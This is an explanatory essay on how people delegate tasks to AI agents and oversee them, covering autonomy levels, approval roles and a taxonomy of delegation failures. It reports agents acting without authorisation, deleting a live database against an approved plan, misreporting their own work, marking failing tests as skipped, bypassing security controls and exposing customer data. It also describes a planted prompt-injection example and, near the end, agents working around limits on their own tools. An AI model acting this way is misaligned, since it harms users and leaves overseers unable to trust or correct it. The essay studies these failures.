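# How people and AI agents divide work, control and responsibility

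## What changes when an AI system acts for someone instead of answering?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to take actions, often many in a row, toward a goal a person has set. Agents send email, change files, run commands and buy things. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to carry out a task, with some freedom in how to do it. Oversight is everything a person does to limit, watch, correct or check the agent before, during and after its work. A chatbot needs less oversight because its work ends in text that somebody reads. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts chatbot exchanges, which are often short and self-contained, with agents that run by themselves for minutes or hours.

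At the end of 2026, people use roughly four kinds of AI agent. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, edit software projects and run commands on a computer. Programmers are no longer their only users. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Browser agents click and type on websites. Desktop agents work across a person's files and applications. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, became available on the web and phones in July (Hale, 2026, *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*). Shopping agents look for goods and sometimes pay for them, but they are a small business so far. A Bain & Co. analysis from November put AI assistants at under 1% of retailers' web traffic (cited in Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping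 agents to the test*).

Suppose someone has to be at a conference in Lisbon. A chatbot can suggest flights and hotels. An agent with access to the person's email account and payment card can take the instruction "book my trip to the Lisbon conference", then buy a plane ticket and book a hotel room, charging both to the card.

### The agent loop

An agent runs as a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the same cycle. A program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request such as "search the mailbox for Lisbon". The model only writes the request, and the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries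 the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a reply with no tool call, and control returns to the user.

For the Lisbon trip the loop might go like this:

1. The agent searches the mailbox and finds the organisers' invitation, with the dates.
2. It opens a flight site, enters the dates and reads the fares.
3. It picks a fare, fills in the traveller's name and card number, and submits the form.
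4. It reads the confirmation page, then does the same for a hotel.
5. It writes "Your trip is booked" and stops.

In Anthropic's example, a person asks an agent to fix some failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success. That takes four passes through the agent's loop, and a bigger job can take dozens of tool calls. The agent doesn't wait for the person between steps unless someone has set the harness to stop and ask.

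Bolin points out that the output of such a system includes more than its closing message. A coding agent's main product is often the code it changes on the user's machine. In the Lisbon case, the product is the ticket, and the message is a report on the purchase written by the same model that chose the fare.

The prompt also keeps growing, and a model can take in only so much text at once. Near the limit, Claude Code's harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out specific instructions from early on. In a long hotel search, for example, it could omit "no more than €150 a night", typed at the start. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts again with every request.

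Whatever the agent reads is added to the same text as the user's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in a web page, email or file to try to redirect an agent that reads it. A message in the traveller's mailbox might contain an instruction for any AI assistant to forward a passport scan to a "visa desk". A chatbot misled by that instruction would give a bad answer, but an agent with access to the mailbox could send the scan. Codex gives the items in its prompt roles that indicate how much weight the model should give each one, but the model still has to weigh them itself.

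An agent can exceed its authority even when no one is attacking it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) describes an earlier set of tests, AuthorizationBench, whose 286 tasks come from 44 real cases of agents doing this. Depending on the setup, agents acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and they did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection.

### What the instruction leaves out

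The request "Book my trip to the Lisbon conference" doesn't specify the airport, the price or whether the fare should be refundable. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that such gaps are unavoidable because people delegate in vague, high-level language, and so hand over discretion along with the task. Older automation left less room for discretion because it worked within a fixed set of actions. An agent fills gaps when it plans (does the trip include the night before?), acts (may it open an airline account in the traveller's name?) and reports (should it mention that the fare is non-refundable?).

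The agent could ask the user, and Pochampally distinguishes two reasons for doing so. The agent may be missing a fact, such as which of two airports the traveller prefers, or it may have all the facts but lack permission. *DelegationBench* illustrates the second case with an instruction to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, is a fair reading of that instruction. Deleting it permanently is a different act, although the same words could describe it.

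Agents often guess when they should ask. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete instructions, found that agents complied less well when constraints were unclear and seldom asked about them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that agents managing software infrastructure also tended to act, with little regard for how much damage a mistake could do. Mistakes were most harmful when the target was unclear. Vague wording about the goal did less harm when only one target was possible. By the same logic, "sort out my Lisbon flight" is probably safe if the mailbox contains one booking and risky if it contains two.

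These guesses matter more than they would in advice because the agent acts on them before the person can check them. Someone who gets the wrong conference dates from a chatbot can catch the error in a minute, before booking anything, but an agent with the wrong dates has already paid for the hotel. How much harm this does depends on how easily it can be undone. A wrong booking with free cancellation is a nuisance, but an email telling colleagues that the traveller will miss Thursday's meeting can only be corrected after they have received it.

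A good result is also not enough if the user didn't authorise the action. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent and found that they objected to unauthorised action rather than to incorrect output. They gave the agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work, but wanted confirmation before irreversible steps that other people would see. By that standard, an agent that buys an excellent flight has still failed a traveller who meant to choose it. Mittal and colleagues use the term "delegation failures" for such departures from what the user expected. They also asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of delegation failure, and the kinds rated as more severe were also considered harder to notice. These ratings are perceptions rather than measured detection rates, but they give little reason to assume that users will notice serious errors.

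### Who is involved

The traveller is the user, who sets the goal and grants the authority. The model and the harness each have a developer. Anthropic develops both for Claude Code, but a travel company could build its own booking agent on the same model. The organisation that deploys the agent, perhaps the traveller's employer, decides which tools and accounts it gets. The airline, the hotel, the card company and the colleagues who receive the emails are outsiders.

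In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe the arrangement as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment it acts on and U the user or institution that delegates. They deliberately exclude affected people from U because these people can bear the consequences without having delegated anything. Affected people therefore need their own ways to learn of an action, contest it and get a remedy.

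The notation also helps readers avoid attributing everything an agent does to the model. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, one OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% of runs in another harness, OpenCode, where it tended to silently do a dry run when it hesitated. If a traveller finds an agent rash, the cause may be the deployer's choice of harness.

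Third parties can also refuse to deal with an agent. Retailers differ in how much access they give shopping agents, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). An airline could likewise refuse an agent that the traveller has authorised.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers, deployers and users should share responsibility for oversight, but that in practice nearly all of it falls on users. Products come with instructions to review and double-check, but give users very few means of doing so.

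### Four moments of oversight

A person can exercise control before the work starts, when the agent proposes a plan, while it acts, and after it has finished.

The traveller can first set limits, such as letting the agent read email but not send it, or giving it a card with a low spending limit. Claude Code's harness lets a developer approve some tools in advance, forbid others, and cap the number of passes through the loop. In the test-fixing example, a cap of two would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. The harness also has a dollar budget, but that covers the cost of running the model. A limit on purchases is a separate control, like the one Wahba says customers can set in OpenAI's "Wallet". Limits work without anyone watching, but only if someone foresaw the problem. They also don't always stop the agent from trying another way. Anthropic notes that when the harness denies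 a tool, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

A person can easily correct an agent's plan before the agent acts on it. If the agent lists the flights, the hotel and the total cost of a trip, the traveller can strike out the 6 a.m. departure before the agent books anything. What the agent then does may still differ from the plan, because fares change before the purchase or for other reasons. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

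While the agent works, the person can watch, interrupt, or answer approval requests, which pause the agent until the person allows or refuses an action. How much of this the person does depends on the role the system's design gives them, which can range from operator to observer. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant with access to a calendar and email, which may reasonably move a routine appointment by itself but may need approval to cancel an important meeting. The assistant has to ask often enough to avoid acting against the person's expectations, but not so often that it becomes useless.

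To review the agent's work afterwards, the traveller reads the closing message, the card statement and perhaps the action trace, which records the agent's steps, explanations and screenshots. This suits mistakes that the traveller can still reverse. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that reviewing outputs is enough on its own, because AI systems make errors in patterns that such review does not detect, and an agent's report can conceal a failure. For example, an itinerary can look correct even if the agent sent the passport scan to a reseller along the way.

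### Trust and reliance

At each of these moments the person has to decide how far to rely on the agent. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-use "disuse", which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. With AI agents, over-reliance means accepting wrong actions or results, and under-use means not letting the agent do work it would have done properly. Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

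Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust does not fully determine reliance. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, and a traveller may distrust an agent but approve its booking because the last cheap seat is going. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See's example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automation too little and rejected controllers that could have helped. People can also trust one function of a system and not another, so a traveller may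 let an agent compare fares but not pay.

Many shoppers seem willing to use AI for help but not to let it buy things for them. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions. Judging by a Visa test in autumn 2026, this caution is fairly well matched to how the agents perform. Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, on 15 shopping trips each, and only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion.

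People can't use an average to decide which purchases to accept. Someone who accepted everything in Visa's test would have been wrong more than four times in ten, while refusing everything would have meant losing the good results. Mirsky and colleagues take appropriate reliance, rather than maximum acceptance, as the design goal. This requires people to tell good results from bad ones, and with an agent they must do so before the purchase or while they can still cancel it.

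### Bainbridge's irony

That judgement can get harder as the machine gets better. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) noted that designers who think the human operator unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator mostly to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator's skills fade without practice, but they have to take over when the process is behaving oddly and calls for more skill than usual. They may also lack knowledge of its current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, which someone called in suddenly by an alarm has no time to do.

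Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy down figures without taking them in. And if the computer was given the job because it can decide faster and consider more factors than a person, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

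Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and point to early evidence that the skills people need for oversight decline as they use AI. How well the analogy holds depends on the task. Losing skill matters little for the Lisbon trip, because booking a flight takes little practice, but it matters more for a programmer who has stopped reading code. Bainbridge's point about current knowledge applies almost unchanged. If the agent pauses after thirty steps to ask whether to accept a "revised itinerary", the traveller may have seen none of those steps and has to reconstruct them or guess.

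An agent on a website can usually just stop, unlike an aircraft in flight, which is one of Bainbridge's harder cases. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and inexpensive. But stopping an agent can sometimes be expensive. If it stops halfway through a booking, the traveller may be left with a non-refundable flight and nowhere to sleep.

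## What roles can the person keep?

An autonomy level describes how much an agent does without a person's involvement, in terms of the role the person still has. That role affects how much the person has to reconstruct when the agent pauses. If an agent booking a trip pauses after thirty steps, a traveller who picked the hotel knows where the booking stands, but one who was only waiting for an alert may know nothing.

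### Ten levels and four functions

The idea of such levels comes from work on underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They set out ten ways to split a job between a person and a computer:

1. The person plans the job and makes every choice, and the computer at most carries it out.
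2. The computer helps by listing options.
3. It lists options and suggests one.
4. It selects an action, which the person may or may not take.
5. It selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. It selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. It does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. It does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. It does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
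10. It also determines whether to do the job at all.

If the person doesn't respond, the system does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead with the action at level 6. The Patriot missile system gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto a launch, and it killed three allied airmen whose aircraft the operators failed to recognise in that time. From level 7 upwards, the person has no say in the action, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out.

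*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions, each with its own level of automation, because a single scale doesn't show which part of a job the computer does. The functions are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An email program might read every message and rank them by urgency, but leave the replies to the person. A mailing tool instead automates the last function, sending a newsletter to 400 clients after a person has decided what it contains.

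Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the level of automation for each function by its likely effects on the person, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. The four functions are harder to separate in an AI agent, because one model reads, ranks and chooses, and it uses tool calls both to search a mailbox and to make a purchase. A deployer can still separate them roughly, for example by giving the agent a tool for reading mail but none for sending it.

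### Five roles for an agent's user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a shorter scale for systems built on language models. It defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and names each level after the user's role.

The names are easy to confuse with those of other schemes. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for a person whom the agent calls on. In *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues (2023), the consultant is an AI that helps when a person calls on it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains.

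| The user is | Who plans | Who acts | How the user exerts control | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | The user | The user, with help from the agent on request | Directs the whole workflow and accepts or rejects each suggestion | How to do the job |
| Collaborator (level 2) | Both | Both, often in parallel | Edits the plan and the work directly, and can take over any task | How to do the job, and what the agent does well and badly |
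| Consultant (level 3) | The agent, with the user's feedback | The agent | Pauses the agent and requests changes by message, perhaps with no way to take over | Their own preferences, and enough of the subject to judge a plan |
| Approver (level 4) | The agent | The agent | Lists the actions that need approval, answers approval requests and supplies passwords | What a proposed action will do, and how to undo it |
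| Observer (level 5) | The agent | The agent | Has only an emergency off-switch | What normal activity looks like, and when to stop it |

The last column is an inference from the work each role leaves to the user.

Suppose an employee comes back from leave to 600 unread messages and has an agent with full access to the mailbox. The task is to clear the inbox.

As an operator, the employee decides what to open and in what order. The agent summarises a long thread when asked and may offer to draft a reply, but it sends nothing until the employee accepts. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes expert work and people still learning a skill.

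With a collaborator-level agent, the work starts from a shared plan. The agent proposes to archive newsletters, sort the rest by project and answer meeting invitations. The employee deletes the last step and keeps all client mail for themselves, and then both get to work. When the agent can't open an encrypted attachment, it reports the problem and the employee decides whether the file matters. If the agent starts putting invoices in the wrong folder, the employee can take over the filing.

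An employee who acts as a consultant does much less of the work. The agent handles all 600 messages, but it submits its plan for comment and asks questions along the way, such as which clients matter most this month. The employee can pause the agent and tell it to redo the filing, but may not be able to edit the results directly. The agent has to choose questions that this person can answer, and ask them at the right time. Feng and colleagues suggest that the agent may need a training period with the user first.

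An approver decides before the work begins which actions need approval, such as deleting anything or sending mail outside the company. The agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It might archive hundreds of messages without asking, then draft a reply to a client and ask the user to approve it. At the consultant level, the agent might ask what to offer the client before writing the reply. Feng and colleagues recommend the approver level for jobs with many low-stakes decisions, where constant questions would wear the user out.

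As an observer, the employee gets an empty inbox and a log. If something blocks the agent, it tries another way. The employee can shut it down but can't redirect it. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse, neither of which describes a working inbox.

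Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 does not clearly fit any of the five roles. If an email program holds each outgoing message for thirty seconds so that an employee can cancel it, the employee has more control than an observer and has to respond less often than an approver. But the employee has to be looking at the screen to cancel a message in time.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. In their example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same at all five levels of autonomy, and only the way the agent involves the user changes. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. Autonomy also differs from the range of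 things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with dozens of tools may stop often for feedback.

Morris and colleagues link autonomy more closely to capability and expect more capable systems to have higher levels of autonomy. But *Coding Agents Are Guessing* showed that the choice of harness affects how often a model asks questions, so developers have some freedom to set the level of autonomy.

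An agent's autonomy is most clearly separate from its capability when the harness enforces the stop. A harness can block the "send" tool until someone clicks to approve, however good or bad the model is. But many of the stops in the five-level scheme depend on the model's ability to recognise when it should ask. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential. A developer who wants a consultant-level agent therefore needs a model that can recognise when it doesn't know a preference of the user's that it needs, because choosing the level doesn't give the model that ability.

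### Autonomy certificates

Developers who choose an agent's level of autonomy can also declare it for outsiders to check. Feng and colleagues propose a digital "autonomy certificate" that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A government agency, a non-profit or a company would issue it. The developer would submit a working agent along with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests and either grant the certificate or send the case back. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so an inbox agent that gained access to the company's payment system would need a renewal.

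Certificates could also help developers combine agents. A group of only level 1 agents would just wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or debug it.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise a standby user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, then by giving advice, and then by doing more of the work. The least help with which the agent succeeds determines its level.

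This procedure has a safety weakness because an agent can fail when working alone for two different reasons. It may stop and wait for a person, as its developer intended, or it may continue without asking and get the job wrong. Both kinds of agent could pass once a user steps in, and both could then receive a low level, even though the second kind would act alone in a real inbox. The *AM-Bench* results suggest that the second kind is common. An issuer would therefore also have to check what an agent does when it needs help and nobody offers any.

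Companies can use the levels without waiting for certificates. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

### One level for a whole product

A person can take on most of the roles in a single session with one product. Within an hour, the employee might edit the agent's plan (as a collaborator), answer a question about tone (as a consultant), approve two replies to clients (as an approver) and go to lunch while the agent archives newsletters (in effect, as an observer).

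The scheme allows for some of this. Agents at the lower levels also stop for missing passwords and consequential actions, so a collaborator will sometimes have to approve things. A certificate also sets only a maximum, but readers can infer little about ordinary use from that. A level 4 certificate would cover both an agent that asks before every email and one that asks only for passwords. The level is also an imperfect guide to risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

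It often works better to assign a level to each action than to a whole system. Archiving a newsletter is easy to reverse, so the employee can leave it to the agent and check the log later. A reply to a client needs an approver. For a resignation letter, the employee should probably be the operator, if they use the agent at all. Mirsky and colleagues' calendar assistant follows the same principle, as does Feng and colleagues' approver, who lists the actions that need approval.

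Somebody has to sort the actions in advance, but an action's type doesn't always show how much is at stake. For example, "Thanks, see you Monday" and "We accept your terms" are both replies to a client, but only the second could commit the sender to a deal.

### The effort each role demands

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down people's ability to oversee them. As part of this argument, they criticize the role schemes of Feng and colleagues and of Parasuraman and colleagues, and one that Mitchell helped to write, for leaving out mental effort. An approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects, follow a plan with many steps and remember what the agent has already done. Before approving one reply that promises delivery on Friday, the employee should know whether the agent has promised the same stock to someone else. An informed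 approval can therefore take more thought than writing the reply, even though the approver only has to click.

Effort also doesn't fall steadily as the machine takes over more of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an older experiment, gave people a fast-changing control task and varied what the computer did. When person and computer generated the options jointly, they performed significantly worse than when either generated them alone. When the computer selected among the options, people had a lower workload and were more aware of the situation, though performance improved only slightly. This is a reason to doubt that the collaborator's role is a safe compromise, but it is weak evidence about work like managing an inbox. Jamieson and Skraaning want research on levels of automation to move away from constrained, artificial situations.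 They agree with their colleague Kaber that models based on human information processing may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems.

The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that a role scheme describes who has authority, and designers need this description before they can measure the burden each role puts on the person. The schemes' creators also considered that burden. Parasuraman and colleagues made mental workload one of their main criteria for choosing a level. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for approvers, and ask how developers could make it easier for collaborators to learn what to delegate.

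That is a good defence of using the roles as a vocabulary for design, but a weaker one for using them in certificates. An issuer could confirm that an agent always waits for approval without learning whether anyone understood what they approved. Feng and colleagues allow another AI to play the user in their evaluation, which wouldn't show how a person responds after dozens of requests in one afternoon. The issuer would have to run the test with people, for as long as they would normally work with the agent, and count the bad actions they let through.

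## How do agents depart from what their users wanted?

Counting the bad actions that people let through requires a definition of "bad". The most detailed attempt at one for delegated work is MANDATE, a classification of delegation failures that Mittal and colleagues published in October 2026, based on complaints from Reddit. It leaves out lack of ability, such as failing to fix a difficult bug, along with outages and general grumbling.

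### What users complain about

The researchers collected 163,487 posts that people wrote in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. More than half came from two communities, one about Anthropic's Claude and one about running language models on one's own hardware. The team first read posts until they had 120 that described a failure, and drew up categories from those. A language model then searched larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, and after a human check this added six categories. Finally, a model labelled the whole collection. It found 4,367 posts describing at least one failure, under 3% of the total, and 6,623 separate instances within them. The classification has 23 categories in seven groups, given here in plain words:

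| Group | Share of instances | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Runs on without progress (15.4%), wastes time or money (9.1%), stops too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Breaks an explicit instruction (13.0%), departs from the expected procedure or agreed plan (11.5%), plans badly (1.8%), keeps to a plan that events have overtaken (0.5%) |
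| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreports its own actions (10.3%), the state of files or services (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its references (0.8%) |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Does work outside the task (7.5%), acts without asking (4.2%), bypasses a security control (1.3%), asks needlessly (1.2%), leaves its assigned role (0.8%), hands too much to other agents (0.6%) |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Sounds too certain (3.6%), gives in to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flatters or over-apologises (1.3%), overrates its own work (0.5%) |
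| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Discloses data to people or tools that shouldn't have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes the check without doing the job |

Most complaints in the largest group are about waste. One user reported that an agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Another watched an agent send 50 items to a language model one by one when a simple lookup would have been enough. Such failures can use up a paid allowance without producing anything, but they rarely damage what the user already has.

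Adherence failures can do much more harm. The researchers paraphrase one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." In a short scenario they wrote based on the posts, a user asks an agent to stop an app from creating two types of notification. The agent's plan describes deleting old notifications as an optional step for later, but the agent then wipes the entire live database. Cases like this are a problem for anyone who relies on reviewing the plan, as the experienced developers in Mitchell and colleagues' account did.

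Users can't always rely on the other obvious check, reading the agent's report, because agents sometimes misrepresent what they did or can do. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. In a much less harmful case, an agent told its user that it couldn't send email, although it had a working connection to Gmail.

In autonomy boundary failures, the agent exceeds the authority the user gave it. One user wanted only recommendations on a document, and the agent began rewriting it. In a scenario from this group, a user tells a coding agent to work in a single folder, but it edits a settings file elsewhere, and does it again after a reminder. That agent also broke an explicit instruction, so the case could have gone under adherence. Which of the two groups a case falls into depends partly on labelling, so small differences between their shares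 don't mean much.

The smaller groups include some of the stranger cases. One agent was supposed to make failing software tests pass, but marked them to be skipped. A customer service agent, measured on how fast it resolved tickets, closed them before customers confirmed their problems were fixed. Another agent gave a user the names and reservation times of a business's customers.

Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about adherence failures fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about termination and resource failures rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users have responded by giving them longer jobs. The fall in adherence complaints fits that explanation, but the rise in the others is weaker evidence, because the shares must add up to 100% and fewer complaints about one thing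 will raise the share of everything else.

### Acting without asking, and asking needlessly

An agent escalates when it stops to ask the user for a decision, and it can do this too little or too much. Mittal and colleagues found 276 instances (4.2%) of "under-escalation", in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without seeking permission. Typically, a coding agent makes some small edits and publishes them to a shared copy of the project before the user has looked at them. They found 81 instances (1.2%) of "over-escalation", in which the user had already allowed the edits but the agent kept presenting plans and waiting for someone to click "continue".

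Few people write a post about an unwanted question that takes a few seconds to answer, so the count doesn't show that agents fail to ask three times as often as they ask needlessly. When the researchers later surveyed users, they rated needless asking as one of the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study also excluded complaints about a product's interface that didn't concern the agent's own decisions, so the count may largely omit approval requests that the harness issues automatically, however much they annoy people.

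### Why these shares are not failure rates

Agents acted without permission in 4.2% of the complaints, but how often they do so across all tasks is unknown. Calculating that rate would require the number of tasks people delegated, including those that went well and that nobody wrote about. Reddit users also choose what to post, and they probably favour damaging or bizarre failures. The sample is mainly about coding and contains little about shopping or email. When checked against human readers, the labelling model found only 66% of the failures they had identified, though 95% of its labels were correct (both figures are averages across the categories).

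Mittal and colleagues tested whether the failures that drew the most complaints on Reddit were also the ones that the most people had experienced. They compared each category's rank on Reddit with the share of survey participants who had experienced it. The correlation was 0.031, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers use the Reddit data only to establish which kinds of failure occur.

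Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) searches 20,574 real coding sessions for points where the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. This method doesn't rely on developers posting complaints, but it misses any failure they didn't notice.

A controlled test can measure how often agents exceed their authority, because the testers know what each agent was allowed to do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives agents harmless tasks that they could finish within their authority, and records whether they exceed it anyway. Claude Code did so in 0.0% of cases when the prompt included a declaration of consent, and in 17.1% of matched cases without one. The second figure is within the range that AuthorizationBench found for unauthorised actions. The gap also shows how much a measured rate depends on the wording of the task. A test that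 spells out the limits may make an agent look safer than it would be with ordinary users, who seldom write such declarations. The testers also insist on logging every route by which an agent could overstep, because they can't count actions that aren't logged, but most users have no comparable log to check.

### What experienced users remember and notice

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people in July and August 2026. Most used agents many times a day, and almost half were software engineers. The researchers first asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and these failures covered 14 of the 23 categories.

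Each participant then read scenarios for five categories and was asked about their own experience of each. With these prompts, every category was familiar to at least one participant. Of the 16 people who read about flattery and excessive apology, 13 had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across all categories, what people recalled unaided had no correlation with what they recognised (−0.06). An employer that only asks staff whether their agents have done anything wrong will therefore get a poor picture of what has happened.

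Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so one person's answer can change a result by six or seven percentage points. The figures for single categories are therefore rough, but the large differences between them are still informative. Agents had given in to 15 of 17 participants against the evidence, and had kept running without progress for 11 of 17. Only 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose information. However, people can only report failures they noticed. Giving in is visible in the agent's reply, but a bypassed control may leave no sign in the conversation, so the true number of people affected by bypassed controls could be higher.

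Participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing information at 4.14. They also considered under-escalation and false reports of the agent's own actions both serious and hard to notice. The failure rated least serious, at 1.83, was an agent misstating which tools it has.

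Some of this pattern may arise because people rated failures they had only imagined. People who had never experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had experienced it. The rarer categories contain more ratings from people without experience, which would make those failures seem both more serious and harder to notice. The survey can't show whether experience makes people better judges or makes them complacent.

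People responded differently depending on what had gone wrong. Among those with experience, the most common response was to change the agent's instructions (36% of their longer-term remedies). Failures of authority led people towards changing permissions, and false reports led them to check the work by hand. One participant threw away an agent's changes, redid the fix, and began reading every edit instead of trusting the agent's summary, yet rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Severity ratings can therefore leave out much of the work a failure causes.

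### Regret over good work

*Assistant or Actor?* found that students objected when an agent acted without authorisation, even if they accepted the result, and calls this "delegation regret". In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, for five tasks: finding a tuition deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a two-day schedule and checking which version of an assignment to submit. After each task they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

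For the email task, students wanted the agent to ask before acting more than for any other task, with an average rating of 4.65 compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the others. They also trusted the agent least on this task, at 3.10 compared with at least 3.80 for the others. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, though most thought the email was adequate or good.

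The task, however, was to draft *and send* the email, so the agent literally did what it was told. One student acknowledged having told it to send the email, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. The students' position makes sense because there was no wording to approve when they gave the instruction. The agent treated their request to send an email as approval of the text it went on to write.

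The email was also the agent's weakest work, rated 3.70 for success against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so its quality may explain some of the lost trust. The schedule is a smaller example, but quality is less likely to explain the students' reaction to it. They rated it 4.30 for success, yet eight of them were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder without telling them. Their wish for the agent to ask first stayed low on that task, at 2.55, so they seem to have wanted to know about the file more than to approve it.

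High stakes alone didn't make students want more control. The assignment check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, but students were content to let the agent do it unprompted. The agent only identified a file, and the student still decided whether to submit it. The email reached another person and couldn't be recalled, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. The study also used one fixed task order and one version of one agent, which sent messages without a preview. The researchers expect stronger reactions when people use their own accounts, which is plausible but untested.

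### Working around a restriction

Agents also sometimes overstep when something blocks their way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data or got around a limit on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than security incidents it reported in July and September.

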